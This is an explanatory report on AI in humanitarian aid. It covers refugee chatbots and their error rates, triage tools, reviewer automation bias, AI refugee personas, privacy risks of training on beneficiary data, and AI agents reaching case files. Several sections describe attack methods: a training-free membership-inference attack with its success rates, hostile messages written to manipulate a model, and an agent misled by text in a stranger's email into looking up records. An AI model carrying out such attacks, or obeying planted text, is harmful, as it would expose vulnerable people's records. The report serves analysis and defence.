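WhatsApp encrypts chats between two people so that Meta can't read them, though Meta still knows who wrote to whom and when. Organisations that handle many chats usually connect through a Meta service that decrypts the messages on Meta's servers before passing them on. Meta can also read messages to Facebook pages. Idris may not realise any of this, because the chat looks like one with his sister.

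People may also use a chatbot on someone else's phone. When CARE, an aid organisation, tried out a WhatsApp chatbot about vaccination in Bangladesh, women used their husbands' phones because they did not trust the service at first. Using a husband's phone did little harm when the subject was vaccination, but a reply about domestic violence could get a woman hurt if her husband saw it.

Signpost's *Guiding Principles* warns that people's messages could reveal their identities, affect their asylum claims or endanger them. Staff who refer a case may share only the relevant details, but an AI system normally receives the entire message unless someone first removes the parts it does not need.

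Early in 2025, Signpost's roadmap included running a language model over its historical messages to develop a classification scheme. People wrote those messages to get help, so this use raises the question of purpose limitation. The roadmap gave two AI projects very high priority but listed "baseline standards for Data Protection" as a medium priority with 0% completed. Signpost already had confidentiality rules, and many other items had barely started, but it would have been better to set the standards before running the model.

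Companies that work with aid organizations on AI tools can also take on military contracts. Nhando (2026), in *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis*, points out that OpenAI, which worked with the IRC on AI tools in 2024, had a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department by early 2026. Some people fleeing a war would not want to write to a military supplier.

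### How good are the answers?

The IRC tested Signpost's assistant for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya before introducing it to users. Moderators and protection officers, who specialise in keeping people safe, scored its answers. Annan (2026), who leads research at the IRC, reports in *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why* that the share of answers that passed rose from 52% to 77%, and that staff said they worked about 70% faster. Because almost one answer in four still failed, a person reviewed every reply, and the most sensitive questions were never sent to the model.

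The pass rate measures whether reviewers judged answers safe, centred on the user and sensitive to trauma, not whether the answers were factually accurate. Signpost's quality framework adds a criterion about managing expectations, because protection officers had noticed the chatbot giving users orders. The framework's developers considered making accuracy a separate criterion, but decided that their chosen criteria covered some of the other factors. A kind, clear answer with the wrong office address could therefore pass if the reviewer did not check the address.

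The AI pilots have served 9,202 people, according to data.org's *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*. If each person had asked one question and nobody had reviewed the replies, about 2,100 people would have received an answer below Signpost's standard. Current models would probably do better than those in the first trial, but they would still depend on the same library.

The IRC now uses AI for more than drafts. Its AI agents have run in eight countries, in some places in direct contact with users, and the IRC describes a design in which they answer directly only when they have proved reliable. In May 2026 it launched Sarah, an AI career coach that chats with survivors of human trafficking and that IRC (2026) calls "agentic". The 77% comes from a trial with human review, so it doesn't show how often these newer agents give users a bad answer.

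### Worse answers in some languages

In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani tested three models on 30 questions about asylum, in English and in Farsi. One evaluator, a Farsi speaker with experience of migration, rated the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe and compliant).

| Model | English | Farsi |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 |
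| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 |

All three models did worse in Farsi, though the gaps are small, the models are now old, and one evaluator can be wrong. A service can't assume that a test in English will show how well it works for people who use other languages.

Many services rely on guardrails, programs that check an answer before it reaches the user. Pakzad and Nissani also tested three of these. One of them, FlowJudge, scored answers too high, and for two of the three models that wrote the answers, it overrated the Farsi answers much more than the English ones. It overrated Mistral's English answers by 0.43 points and its Farsi answers, which were worse, by 1.18. When the researchers translated the safety rules from English to Farsi and left the answer unchanged, the score from another guardrail, Glider, changed by at least two points in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on the model.

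The guardrails also could not look anything up. When asked how long an Iranian in Milan has to appeal against a rejected asylum claim, the models gave periods of around 15 and 30 days, and the answer sometimes differed between the two languages. Someone who misses the deadline could lose their right to stay, yet FlowJudge still rated answers as fully compliant. Some advice is dangerous only because of who receives it. "Contact your embassy" is sensible for a tourist who has lost a passport, but it could expose a political refugee to the government they fled.

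InfoSheba, Signpost's service in Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh, has a harder problem because many Rohingya there can't read and their language has little written material for a model to learn from. Chittagonian, the local language, is similar to Rohingya, but not similar enough to replace it. In CLEAR Global's *Learning review of language inclusion in the Rohingya response* (2023), 74% of respondents said their organisation still used Chittagonian-speaking staff to talk to Rohingya. A human reviewer who speaks Chittagonian might therefore misunderstand a voice message in the same way as the software. InfoSheba's chatbot seems to have no public accuracy figures, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

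A chatbot can still be useful if it gets a problem to the right person. In The National's opinion piece on AI and aid, a Rohingya woman called Razia loses her place on a food register by mistake, and a chatbot passes her case to someone who reinstates her within a day. Azmat, an elderly man who can't update his biometrics, loses his aid and finds nobody to appeal to. The piece gives little detail about either case, but it rightly credits Razia's reinstatement to a person with the power to correct the register.

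### The Irish justice department's chatbots

Ireland's asylum office closed its phone line in August 2024. In early 2025, its automatic email reply suggested a chatbot, Erin, for urgent questions. Dublin Inquirer checked Erin's answers with an immigration solicitor, Wendy Lyon, in *For "urgent" questions, the Department of Justice directs asylum seekers to a chatbot*. Erin told people who wanted to visit a dying relative to apply to the wrong unit for a travel document, and did not mention that officials often refuse permission to leave. When asked whether a lawyer could come to the asylum interview, it suggested emailing to ask, although the office cannot refuse. Its disclaimer, in English, rejected responsibility for errors.

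Erin and the first version of Tara, the department's chatbot for citizenship and other immigration questions, used scripted answers, not AI, so people had written the mistakes. The department retired Erin, as the justice minister told parliament that November, and rebuilt Tara on Microsoft's Copilot.

According to Dublin Inquirer's *Was the Department of Justice using experimental chatbots to give immigration advice?*, officials marked almost all of the new Tara chatbot's test answers as correct. Lyon disagreed with some of them. One answer was that any adult who had lived in Ireland legally for five years could apply for citizenship, but years on a student permit don't count. Another advised a person who had become an EU citizen to apply for rights as an EU citizen's relative. The department did not say whether a lawyer had checked the answers. A scripted chatbot's error is the same for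 everyone and easy to fix once someone finds it, whereas a language model can give the next person a different wrong answer.

Ireland's Department of Justice told the Irish Examiner (*Department of Justice criticised for using AI to manage immigration status*) that the tool relies only on published information and does not process personal data. This is hard to reconcile with the tool's purpose, which includes helping applicants manage their application status. People in trouble also type their names and stories into chatbots whether or not the designers want them to. The Irish Times (2025) reported that one of the department's AI tools can gather several queries from the same person, though civil servants issue the final responses.

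The Irish Council for Civil Liberties says the department carried out no tender or risk assessment. The minister says it has appropriate risk assessment and oversight. Publishing the assessment would settle at least that part of the dispute.

### Two ways to get triage wrong

Triage tools sort messages by urgency. UNHCR receives thousands of emails a month from refugees and asylum seekers, and its office for Asia and the Pacific helped develop an AI tool that detects likely duplicates, groups requests by subject and helps with triage. UNHCR's *CareLine* (2026) stresses that the agency's staff still make every decision that affects a person, but it gives no accuracy figures.

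The obvious error is to rank an urgent message too low. Idris's message is mostly about an appointment, so a program could correctly label it "asylum interview" and still miss the mention of a knife. Duplicate detection carries a similar risk, because a frightened person's second email may repeat the first almost word for word but add that the men have now found the house.

False alarms can also cause staff to miss emergencies. Suppose a service gets 1,000 messages a day, 20 of them urgent, and staff can deal with 100 flagged messages a day, in no particular order. If false alarms push the number of flagged messages above 100, staff may not reach some of the urgent ones that day.

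| Setting | Urgent messages flagged | False alarms | Urgent messages staff reach that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 5% of ordinary messages | 18 | 49 | 18 |
| Flags 20% of ordinary messages | 19 | 196 | About 9 |

The more sensitive setting catches one more emergency, but staff then reach only half as many emergencies in time. The right setting therefore depends on how many staff are on duty, and an agency that cuts staff has to adjust it.

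As with displacement forecasts, accuracy is a poor measure here, since a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. Experiments on sorting messages for the IRC reached about 99% accuracy at identifying high-risk messages, but they used invented messages, which are probably clearer than what a scared person types on an old phone. An agency needs to know how many real emergencies its tool misses, and it can only find out by having people read a random sample of the messages it did not flag.

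The harm from a missed emergency depends on what happens to the message next. If staff eventually read every message, Idris waits until they reach his, but if a chatbot answers every message and flags none, he gets a helpful reply about his appointment and perhaps nobody ever reads about the knife.

Signpost's rules also call for a specialist when someone repeatedly fails to get a service. No program can recognise this from one message. It needs the earlier conversations, so the service has to keep them for longer, and a thief or a government could then get hold of them.

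Sometimes the text doesn't show the danger. Signpost's handbook describes a group facing a night in snow and ice. Staff intervened because some of the group were likely to be children, elderly, pregnant or ill.

### Why a reviewer approves a bad draft

Human review is the main safeguard in almost all of these services, but it can be weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests even when there are signs that it is wrong. A moderator with 60 open tickets may approve a fluent draft because most of the earlier drafts were fine and approving takes one click, while checking means finding the source article and perhaps calling the office.

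In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others, although all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. An online experiment with 2,784 people, also from 2025, found that participants accepted more wrong AI suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. Moderators are in this position, because when they reject a draft they have to write a reply themselves. Neither experiment involved aid workers, who know their users and may be more careful than the participants, but may also be more tired.

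The Irish officials who approved Tara's wrong answers may have shown automation bias, or they may not have known the law. Reviewers need both the time and the knowledge to object to a wrong answer.

Omissions are especially hard to notice. When the British Home Office tested AI summaries of asylum interviews, nearly one in ten was inaccurate or incomplete (Byline Times, 2025). For its evaluation, the UK government asked the officials in the trial to log their own cases, 334 with the tool and 95 without, but an official who reads only the summary can't tell when a detail is missing.

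Better drafts may also make reviewers worse at catching errors. If 23 of 100 drafts are bad and a moderator catches 80% of them, about five reach users. If only five are bad but the moderator has stopped expecting errors and catches one, four still reach users.

Signpost aimed in its roadmap to use automatic evaluation to cut the time people spend evaluating answers by 80%. If the evaluator is another language model, it may share the first one's weaknesses, as the guardrails did in Farsi. A simple way to check the moderators is to add drafts with known errors to their queue and count how many they catch. A service could also have moderators answer some questions before they see the draft. Doing so would lose some of the 70% gain in speed, but part of that gain may have come from checking less.

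Some messages may be hostile, with text written to manipulate the model, and a reviewer who skims will miss that as well.

### Asking a simulated refugee

Eduardo Albrecht of the UN University used AI to create two personas. "Ask Amina" simulates a refugee woman in Metche, a camp in Chad, and "Ask Abdalla" simulates a fighter in the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's war. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes how "anthropologist agents", AI systems that gather cultural and contextual information, built the library that each persona draws on.

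Albrecht tested Amina against real survey data on nutrition, refugee assistance and conflict that the persona had not been given, and it answered 80% of the questions correctly. The intended uses are rapid assessments where surveyors can't go and training staff, with Abdalla as a practice partner for negotiators. This would be useful because surveys are slow and sometimes dangerous, interpreters distort answers, and people may tell an aid worker what they think will get them food. A persona also spares refugees another questionnaire, which helps with data minimisation.

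Aid workers, mediators and development experts who saw the personas at a workshop were skeptical. One asked why anyone needed an artificial refugee when millions of real ones can speak for themselves. Others feared that the personas would reinforce biases or play down real suffering. In *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*, Albrecht (2025) takes these objections seriously and argues that personas should complement contact with refugees, and that the communities they portray should have the right to approve, change or reject them.

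The 80% accuracy figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Like a displacement forecast, it needs a baseline, because someone who has never been to Chad could guess many answers about a refugee camp. The persona also gives only one answer to each question. If most families in Metche eat once a day and a few eat nothing, Amina's answer can be right for the camp overall and still leave out the families who most need help. The persona was wrong about one question in five, and in a place that surveyors can't reach, nobody could tell which answers were wrong.

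It seems reasonable to practise an interview or a negotiation with an AI persona, since a trainer can correct the mistakes, but not to use one to decide how much food to send. The temptation to use personas for such decisions will grow as budgets shrink, because they are always available.

### Has anyone measured harm to users?

In 2023 the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies found little information on the results and risks of humanitarian chatbots. Much more has been published since, but mostly about reach, speed and the quality of drafts. No service seems to have published a count of users who missed a deadline, went to the wrong place or stayed in danger because of an AI reply. There also seem to be no published figures on how many emergencies humanitarian triage tools have missed.

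CARE asked users of its chatbot in Bangladesh what they had learned, and reported a 24% increase in their understanding of vaccination. But many people believed that a human was writing to them and waited for personal replies. Someone who believes that in an emergency may stop looking for help elsewhere.

A fair assessment should also consider what people would do without the service. Some would send an email and get no reply. Pakzad and Nissani write that displaced people already ask general-purpose chatbots sensitive questions, including some they hesitate to ask a humanitarian service. A reviewed answer from Signpost is very likely safer than a general-purpose chatbot's answer. An unreviewed one might be safer too, since it draws on a local library, but no published comparison shows this.

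A service could measure harm without much difficulty by contacting a random sample of users after a month and asking whether the advice was right and what happened when they followed it. But it would have to keep their phone numbers until then, and a message a month later can endanger someone who shares a phone. The service could ask at the end of each chat whether a follow-up is welcome and safe, and delete everyone else's number on schedule. The people in the greatest danger would be the least likely to agree, so the survey would still underestimate the harm.

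## Can a model be trained on beneficiary data safely?

Aid organisations hold registration files, household surveys, complaints and years of chat messages, all of which could help to train better models. The danger to the people in these records depends mainly on how a model uses them, and there are four main ways it can do so.

An organisation can train a model from scratch, using only its own data. No aid agency has enough text to do this with a modern language model, but it is routine with small models. The formula for Syrian refugees in Lebanon, for example, is a short list of weights. The list is too short to store thousands of household records, so it reveals very little about any one family. Some other small models are riskier. Nearest-neighbour methods, for example, score a household by comparing it with similar ones in the training data, so the model contains those records.

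Fine-tuning continues an existing model's training on a smaller collection, such as 10,000 complaints, so that it learns the organisation's languages and categories. It is the option an agency is most likely to consider for text, and it carries the highest risk of memorisation.

A system can also look up records when it answers a question, as Signpost's assistant does with its articles. The records stay in a database and the model's weights don't change, so the model can't memorise them. Staff can correct or delete a record as usual, provided they also remove it from the search index and the logs. But the model reads the full record whenever it answers a question about it, so the main danger is that someone who shouldn't see the record asks about it.

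Finally, the company that supplies a tool may train its own models on what staff type into it. The agency then can't tell which records the company used or who will use the resulting model. OCHA rules out such training for the Humanitarian Data Exchange (HDX), its platform for sharing humanitarian data. Language models scan uploads for sensitive content, but OCHA's *HDX Terms of Service* state that the data they scan stays on UN servers and doesn't train any public model. Google's software also scans many of the files, but Google does not keep them. An aid worker who pastes an interview into a personal chatbot account may have no such assurance.

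### How training data can come back out

Training a language model means adjusting its weights so that the next word of each training text becomes more probable. General patterns of language are enough to predict ordinary sentences, but not Mariam's phone number. Training can make the number more probable only by storing something about it in the weights, which is called memorisation. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an early language model, could reproduce passages of its training text word for word.

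Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Someone who already has the record, or can guess it, may learn a secret from the answer. If an agency trained a model only on asylum interviews or on notes from an HIV clinic, the answer could show that a person had sought asylum or was ill. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's data protection regulators coordinate, gives a milder example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). Anyone who can infer that Alex's data was in a rowing club's dataset knows that Alex is a member.

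Early attacks of this kind, from 2017 onwards, required the attacker to train many imitation models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes one that requires no training. The attacker runs a text through the fine-tuned model and the original model it came from, and looks only at the words that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. If the text was in the training data, fine-tuning will usually have made even these words somewhat more probable. The attacker divides the total increase in probability by the total decrease, and takes a high ratio as a sign that the text was in the training data.

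The table shows the share of training texts that the attack found when it wrongly flagged 1% of other texts. The texts were short news passages.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion weights | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, which leaves less room for memorisation. This precaution is easy to take but unreliable. On another collection of news texts, the attack found 46.7% of the training texts even when Llama-2 was trained with LoRA.

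Suppose an agency fine-tunes a model on short registration entries for 10,000 people, and a hostile government can reconstruct the likely entries of 100,000 people, including those 10,000. At the rates for Llama-2 in the table, the attack on a fully fine-tuned model would correctly flag 9,900 people as being in the training data and wrongly flag 900, so about 92% of its flags would be correct. With LoRA it would flag 1,760 correctly and 900 wrongly, so about two-thirds would be correct. The government would need almost the exact text of each entry, which is plausible for a form with a few fields but not for a long interview. It would also need the probabilities that the model gives to each word. An agency can hide these by offering only a chat window, but this won't help if someone steals the model.

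Training from scratch on a very large collection is less risky for each person in it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models to run one of the strongest known attacks at this scale. They measured how often the attack gave a training text a higher score than an unseen text, where guessing would achieve 50%. Under ordinary training conditions, the result always stayed below 70%. It rose from 62% to 74% when a model went through half the data twice instead of all of it once. Repetition is normal in fine-tuning, where the collection is small. In one of the tests by Ilić and colleagues, the attack found 54% of the training texts after one pass through the data and 90% after three.

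Hayes and colleagues also found no link between how easily an attacker could extract a text and how easily an attacker could tell that it had been in the training data. Checking whether an agency's model recites case notes therefore doesn't test for membership inference.

A supplier that reuses an agency's inputs might add them to a very large general training set, where a single complaint would probably be hard to detect. It might instead fine-tune a product on customers' chats, which would be much riskier. The agency usually can't find out which of these the supplier does.

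### Removing names and measuring the risk

Most organisations start by deleting names, phone numbers and identity numbers. This is worth doing because a model can't repeat a phone number that wasn't in its training data, but people can still be recognisable from other details. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Improving the Management of Sensitive Data on HDX* gives the example of a 24-year-old widow in a particular camp, whom her neighbours would recognise without a name. A written complaint is even harder to anonymise because the events it describes may identify the person who wrote it.

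Anonymous data can also become identifiable over time. The EDPB expects AI, and agents in particular, to make re-identification quicker and cheaper. It also notes in its draft guidelines that a leak elsewhere can supply the information needed to recognise people in a dataset. Whoever copied the Gaza records in May 2026 could try to match them with any survey of the same households, even one without names. Organisations that have published surveys from Gaza should therefore reassess them.

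Statistical disclosure control goes further than deleting names. Pouye and Sahlu describe how HDX staff apply it to household surveys that organisations want to publish on HDX. The staff first choose the key variables, which are traits an outsider might know. Software then estimates each respondent's risk of being re-identified. If the risk is too high, the organisation or the staff make the data less specific, estimate the risk again and measure how much information the changes removed.

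OCHA's threshold for publication is a "global risk" of 3%, and the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Read the Assessment Results* warns that this is often the average of the individual risks. If 20 people in a survey of 1,000 were identifiable with certainty and the other 980 had a risk of 0.9% each, the average would be only 2.9%. HDX staff therefore look at the individual scores as well. One of the three criteria in the EDPB's draft is stricter and allows no combination of traits that is unique to one person. The survey would probably fail it because of those 20 people, and the organisation would have to investigate further before calling the data anonymous.

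OCHA set the 3% threshold for sharing surveys, but it also works well for training models. A model can't learn anything from a treated table that a person couldn't, so a table that is safe to publish is also safe to train on. However, the treatment removes unusual households, so a selection formula trained on the treated data would be based on even less information about them. Pouye and Sahlu explain that if the treatment removes too much information, HDX may advise the organisation to keep the original data and share it only on request.

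### Synthetic data and federated training

Synthetic data are invented records that resemble real ones. Rausch and colleagues invented theirs from scratch to test xDup, and such records can't expose any real refugee. The more common method is to train a model on the real records and have it generate new ones, but that model can memorise records too. If the real data contain one household of seven with a blind grandfather, the model may copy it, which exposes the family, or leave it out, which makes the data less useful for families like theirs. The EDPB treats synthetic data like AI models in this respect, because someone who already knows part of a person's record may be able to infer the rest from either. Synthetic data can also be too tidy, as the messages in the IRC's triage experiments probably were.

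Federated training lets several organizations train a shared model without sharing their records. Suppose UNHCR and four NGOs in Chad want a common model to sort complaints. A central server sends each of them the current model. Each trains it on its own complaints and sends back only the changes to the weights. The server averages the changes, updates the model and starts the next round. The organizations don't need a joint database, so a thief or a soldier who gets into one office finds only that office's records.

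But the changes to the weights come from the records and can reveal something about them, especially if one office's data are few or unusual. Cryptography can hide each office's contribution so that the server sees only the total. Federated training therefore solves a problem of sharing and storage, but the finished model can still memorise training data just as if all the complaints had been in one place. It also needs reliable electricity, connections and compatible records in every office, which many field offices don't have.

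### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is the only one of these safeguards that comes with a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a person from the result. It compares two situations, one in which Mariam's data are in the training set and one in which they are not. A training method is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every possible result,

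probability of the result with her data ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without her data

and the same holds the other way round. Someone who studies the finished model in order to find out whether she was in the data starts with some prior odds. By Bayes' rule, the odds afterwards equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities. That ratio can't exceed e^ε, so

posterior odds ≤ e^ε × prior odds

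If ε = 1, even odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of 73%. Someone who was 1% sure could become at most 2.7% sure. This limit holds whatever else the person knows and however much computing power they have, so a leak of another database can't weaken it as it can weaken statistical disclosure control.

The guarantee depends on what counts as one unit of data. If a method protects individuals, removing a household of six takes six steps, and each step can multiply the odds by e^ε, so the limit for the household is e^(6ε). With ε = 1, even odds could become 403 to 1, or 99.75% certainty, which is effectively no protection. Aid records mostly describe households whose members share a village, tent and ration card, so an agency should protect the household as one unit or, for a household of six, set each person's ε to a sixth of the household's value. Either way, the training needs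 more noise.

Training consists of many small steps. At each step, the method calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size to that size, sums the changes, and adds random noise large enough to hide any one of them. Each step loses some privacy, and an accounting method adds up the total loss. In practice, the guarantee also has a second parameter, δ, which is roughly the probability that the limit fails.

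The best-known recent example is VaultGemma, a Google language model with 1 billion weights. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that they trained it with differential privacy from the start, with ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in nine billion. They gave it 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each of roughly a million samples of its training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas every ordinary version of Gemma showed some.

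VaultGemma's privacy guarantee made it less accurate. It answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, whereas an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size answered 40%. Sinha and colleagues judged it about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee also applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. If someone's story filled five sequences, ε for that person would be 10, and the guarantee would be practically meaningless.

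An agency would more likely take an ordinary model and fine-tune it with differential privacy. This protects the complaints the agency adds, but not the people whose data were in the original training set. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measured how much accuracy two small models lost when fine-tuned this way.

| | No differential privacy | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
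|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible certainty about one record, from even odds | No limit | 95.3% | 99.97% |
| Sorting news by topic, Llama 3.2 1B | 90.1% | 75.3% | 77.1% |
| Sorting news by topic, VaultGemma 1B | 90.7% | 82.5% | 83.9% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5% | 46.2% | 48.3% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another, VaultGemma 1B | 59.9% | 36.3% | 37.7% |

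Sorting news is quite similar to sorting complaints. If the Llama figures held there, misfiled complaints would rise from about 100 to about 250 in every 1,000. The second task has three possible answers, so guessing would be right about a third of the time, and VaultGemma did little better. Larger models might lose less accuracy.

Raising ε from 3 to 8 improved accuracy by only one or two points, so an agency gains little by accepting the weaker guarantee. The guarantee limits the worst case, and known attacks usually achieve much less than that limit allows. A model with ε = 8 may well resist all of them, but at that value the guarantee alone is no longer a reason to believe so.

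Differential privacy also doesn't limit what a model learns about people like Mariam, whatever the value of ε. It limits only what the model reveals about her because she was in the data. If the model learns that families from her district often sell their rations, that pattern may count against her even if she never answered a survey.

### Is training a compatible purpose?

People gave their data to get help, so a new use has to pass the compatibility test. Using last year's complaints to retrain the same help desk's complaint sorter is close to what callers could expect, but using them to train a supplier's general product is not, even if that product has humanitarian benefits. Vinck and Pham call the broader risk "intelligence extraction", meaning turning people's experience into models without giving them a say in what the models emphasise or ignore.

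Under the EDPB draft, organisations need a legal basis even to anonymise personal data before training a model on it, because anonymisation is itself a use of that data. They should also tell people that they anonymise their data, and should not call data anonymous if someone can still identify the people in it.

Suppliers may have more room to argue that the data they receive isn't personal. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that data labelled with codes instead of names may not be personal data for a recipient who can't work out who the people are. The law firm Lewis Silkin expects this to benefit organisations that train AI on other people's datasets (*It's nothing personal*, 2025). But the aid agency can still identify people, so it has to tell them who will receive their data. According to the EDPB, a supplier that works only on the agency's instructions must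 also treat the data as personal. The argument is therefore open mainly to a supplier that uses the data for its own purposes, which is probably the use beneficiaries would like least.

A supplier also cannot easily rely on the 2025 ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Cologne that allowed Meta to train on its users' public posts in Germany. The court accepted the use of sensitive details partly because users had published them themselves (Freshfields, 2025), whereas Mariam told a caseworker about her illness in private.

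### When is the model itself personal data?

If a model counts as personal data, all the duties that apply to the files also apply to the model, including those on security, transfers and deletion. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejected the idea that a trained model is always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in the training set, or of getting it by asking questions, using any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A model built to provide information about the people in its training data can never count as anonymous. An assistant fine-tuned on case files so that staff can ask it about Mariam would therefore be personal data.

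A model for sorting complaints could pass, but the agency would have to provide evidence. The results of Ilić and colleagues make this harder for fine-tuned models, because their attack needs few resources and little expertise. On one set of texts, it found 66% of the training data, compared with 17.5% for the best previous attack. An agency that tested its model with the older attack would have greatly overestimated the model's safety.

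The EDPB also considered unlawfully trained models. If such a model still contains personal data, an organisation that uses it should have checked where the data came from. An NGO bound by the GDPR therefore has a reason to ask its AI supplier about training data, even if that data includes none of the NGO's own beneficiaries.

Courts have since disagreed about whether a model contains what it can reproduce, though the cases so far have concerned copyright. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its model had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them almost in full. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* argues that this ruling has consequences for data protection. A second German judgment, on 31 July 2026, also treated memorisation as copying, but Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that it isn't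 final. Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, contrasts the Munich ruling with the English case *Getty Images v Stability AI*, where the court found that an image model did not store copies of the pictures it was trained on.

The definition of personal data may also change, because the European Commission has proposed narrowing it. The National Law Review reported that the EDPB and another EU data protection body expressed marked unease about the proposal in February 2026. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation were open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). None of this binds UNHCR or WFP, but they could adopt the EDPB's test, since their policies also exclude anonymous data.

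### Can anyone delete a person from a trained model?

Deleting Mariam's row from a database takes a second, but her data's influence on a model is spread across its weights. The only certain way to remove it is to retrain the model without her data. For a selection formula, this takes almost no time. Fine-tuning doesn't take much computing either, since each run by Ilić and colleagues took less than an hour on one graphics processor, including the tests. An agency could collect deletion requests and retrain every month, as long as it records which data each version was trained on and destroys the old versions. Monthly retraining is reasonable for a complaint sorter but may be too slow if someone is in immediate danger.

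If a supplier trained a large model from scratch, retraining it to remove one person's data is unrealistic. Machine unlearning methods try to remove a record's influence without full retraining, but it is hard to prove that they have worked, because a better attack may later reveal traces that current attacks miss. A filter that blocks Mariam's name in the model's answers leaves her data in the weights. If the supplier has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies. These difficulties are a strong reason to keep individual records in a database that the model queries, where they can be deleted normally.

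### Does leaving refugees out produce worse models?

The main argument for training on beneficiary data is that models trained without it may work badly for beneficiaries. Haas (2025), in *How AI learns, and what it misses*, an essay on an ICRC blog, notes that remote, marginalised and linguistically diverse communities are often missing from the data that shape AI, and that models tend to perform worse for them. Keeping refugees' data out of training to protect them could therefore give them worse translations, more false matches and less accurate selection for aid.

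The chatbots did worse in Farsi, and the face matchers made more errors with people from East and West Africa, which supports the first half of this argument. But it doesn't follow that the missing data have to come from case files and registers. A model that works poorly in Rohingya needs recordings of spoken Rohingya, and paid volunteers could record everyday conversations that reveal nothing about anyone's flight or health. A selection formula needs a representative survey of a few thousand households, and adding millions of registration entries would not help it identify people who never registered. Haas also argues that the data are often bad rather than scarce, and that adding more can repeat the same bias.

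The argument for training on real data is stronger for tasks where volunteers can't easily produce a convincing imitation, such as a frightened complaint or a farmer's worn fingerprints. But an agency can check whether a model fails on such material without training on it. It can run the model on a few hundred real messages on its own computer and count the errors, and the messages never enter the model's weights. If the model does badly, the agency has a specific reason to train on similar messages and can limit the training to those.

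Differential privacy limits how much any one person can influence a model, so noise hides patterns that only a few people share. If a collection of 10,000 complaints includes some from 30 speakers of a minority language, a model trained with differential privacy may learn almost nothing from them, with little effect on its average accuracy. An agency that uses differential privacy therefore has to measure errors separately for each language and group. If a group is too small for the model to learn from it safely, a person who speaks the group's language should read its complaints.

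## What changes when an AI agent can open the records?

An AI agent that works with Mariam's file needs permission to open it, even if the file stays in a database and out of a model's weights. Anyone who can influence the agent may be able to misuse that permission.

### How an agent gets to a file

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it turns some of that text into actions. Suppose a caseworker asks why Mariam's family got no food in May. The program sends the model the question and a description of the available tools, such as one that looks up payments. The model outputs a request to use this tool for Mariam's case. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The model may then output a request for her complaints or registration entry, and the process repeats until it writes an answer or takes an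 action, such as changing her address.

The program presents a credential (a password or digital key) with each lookup. The database checks what the credential allows, but the credential doesn't show what prompted the lookup. A lookup prompted by the caseworker's question therefore looks the same as one prompted by a sentence in a stranger's email.

Programmers used to build a separate link between each assistant and each data source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, replaces these links with a common connector. A data holder sets up one MCP server with a list of tools, and any compatible assistant can use them. The World Bank's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) for AI-centric Data Dissemination* gives the example of a tool that retrieves a development indicator. The model supplies the indicator, the country, the first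 year and the last year, and can't use the tool for anything else. The same design would work for case files, where a tool that returns the ration status of one case would expose far less data than one that accepts any search.

### What agents can already reach

Independent developers built the first connectors for open humanitarian data. Tynes (2025), in *Open-source ReliefWeb Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, announced one for ReliefWeb, OCHA's site for humanitarian reports, which lets people ask an assistant for a list of recent disasters. An OCHA employee replied that the ReliefWeb team was looking into an official connector, possibly as part of a broader humanitarian one. There seems to be no official connector yet. cyanheads' *@cyanheads/reliefweb-mcp-server* offers nine tools for searching and reading ReliefWeb material. MCP Market's *HDX Humanitarian Data* lists a connector for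 HDX with 33 tools, on subjects such as food security and affected populations.

Agents and bots also use these sites without a connector. HDX had 5.8 million unique users in 2025, up from 1.4 million the year before, and the Centre for Humanitarian Data attributes the increase to automated traffic. Server demand sometimes reached 20 to 30 times the usual level. Some visitors leave no identifying details, so staff can't tell whether they are people, useful agents or hostile bots.

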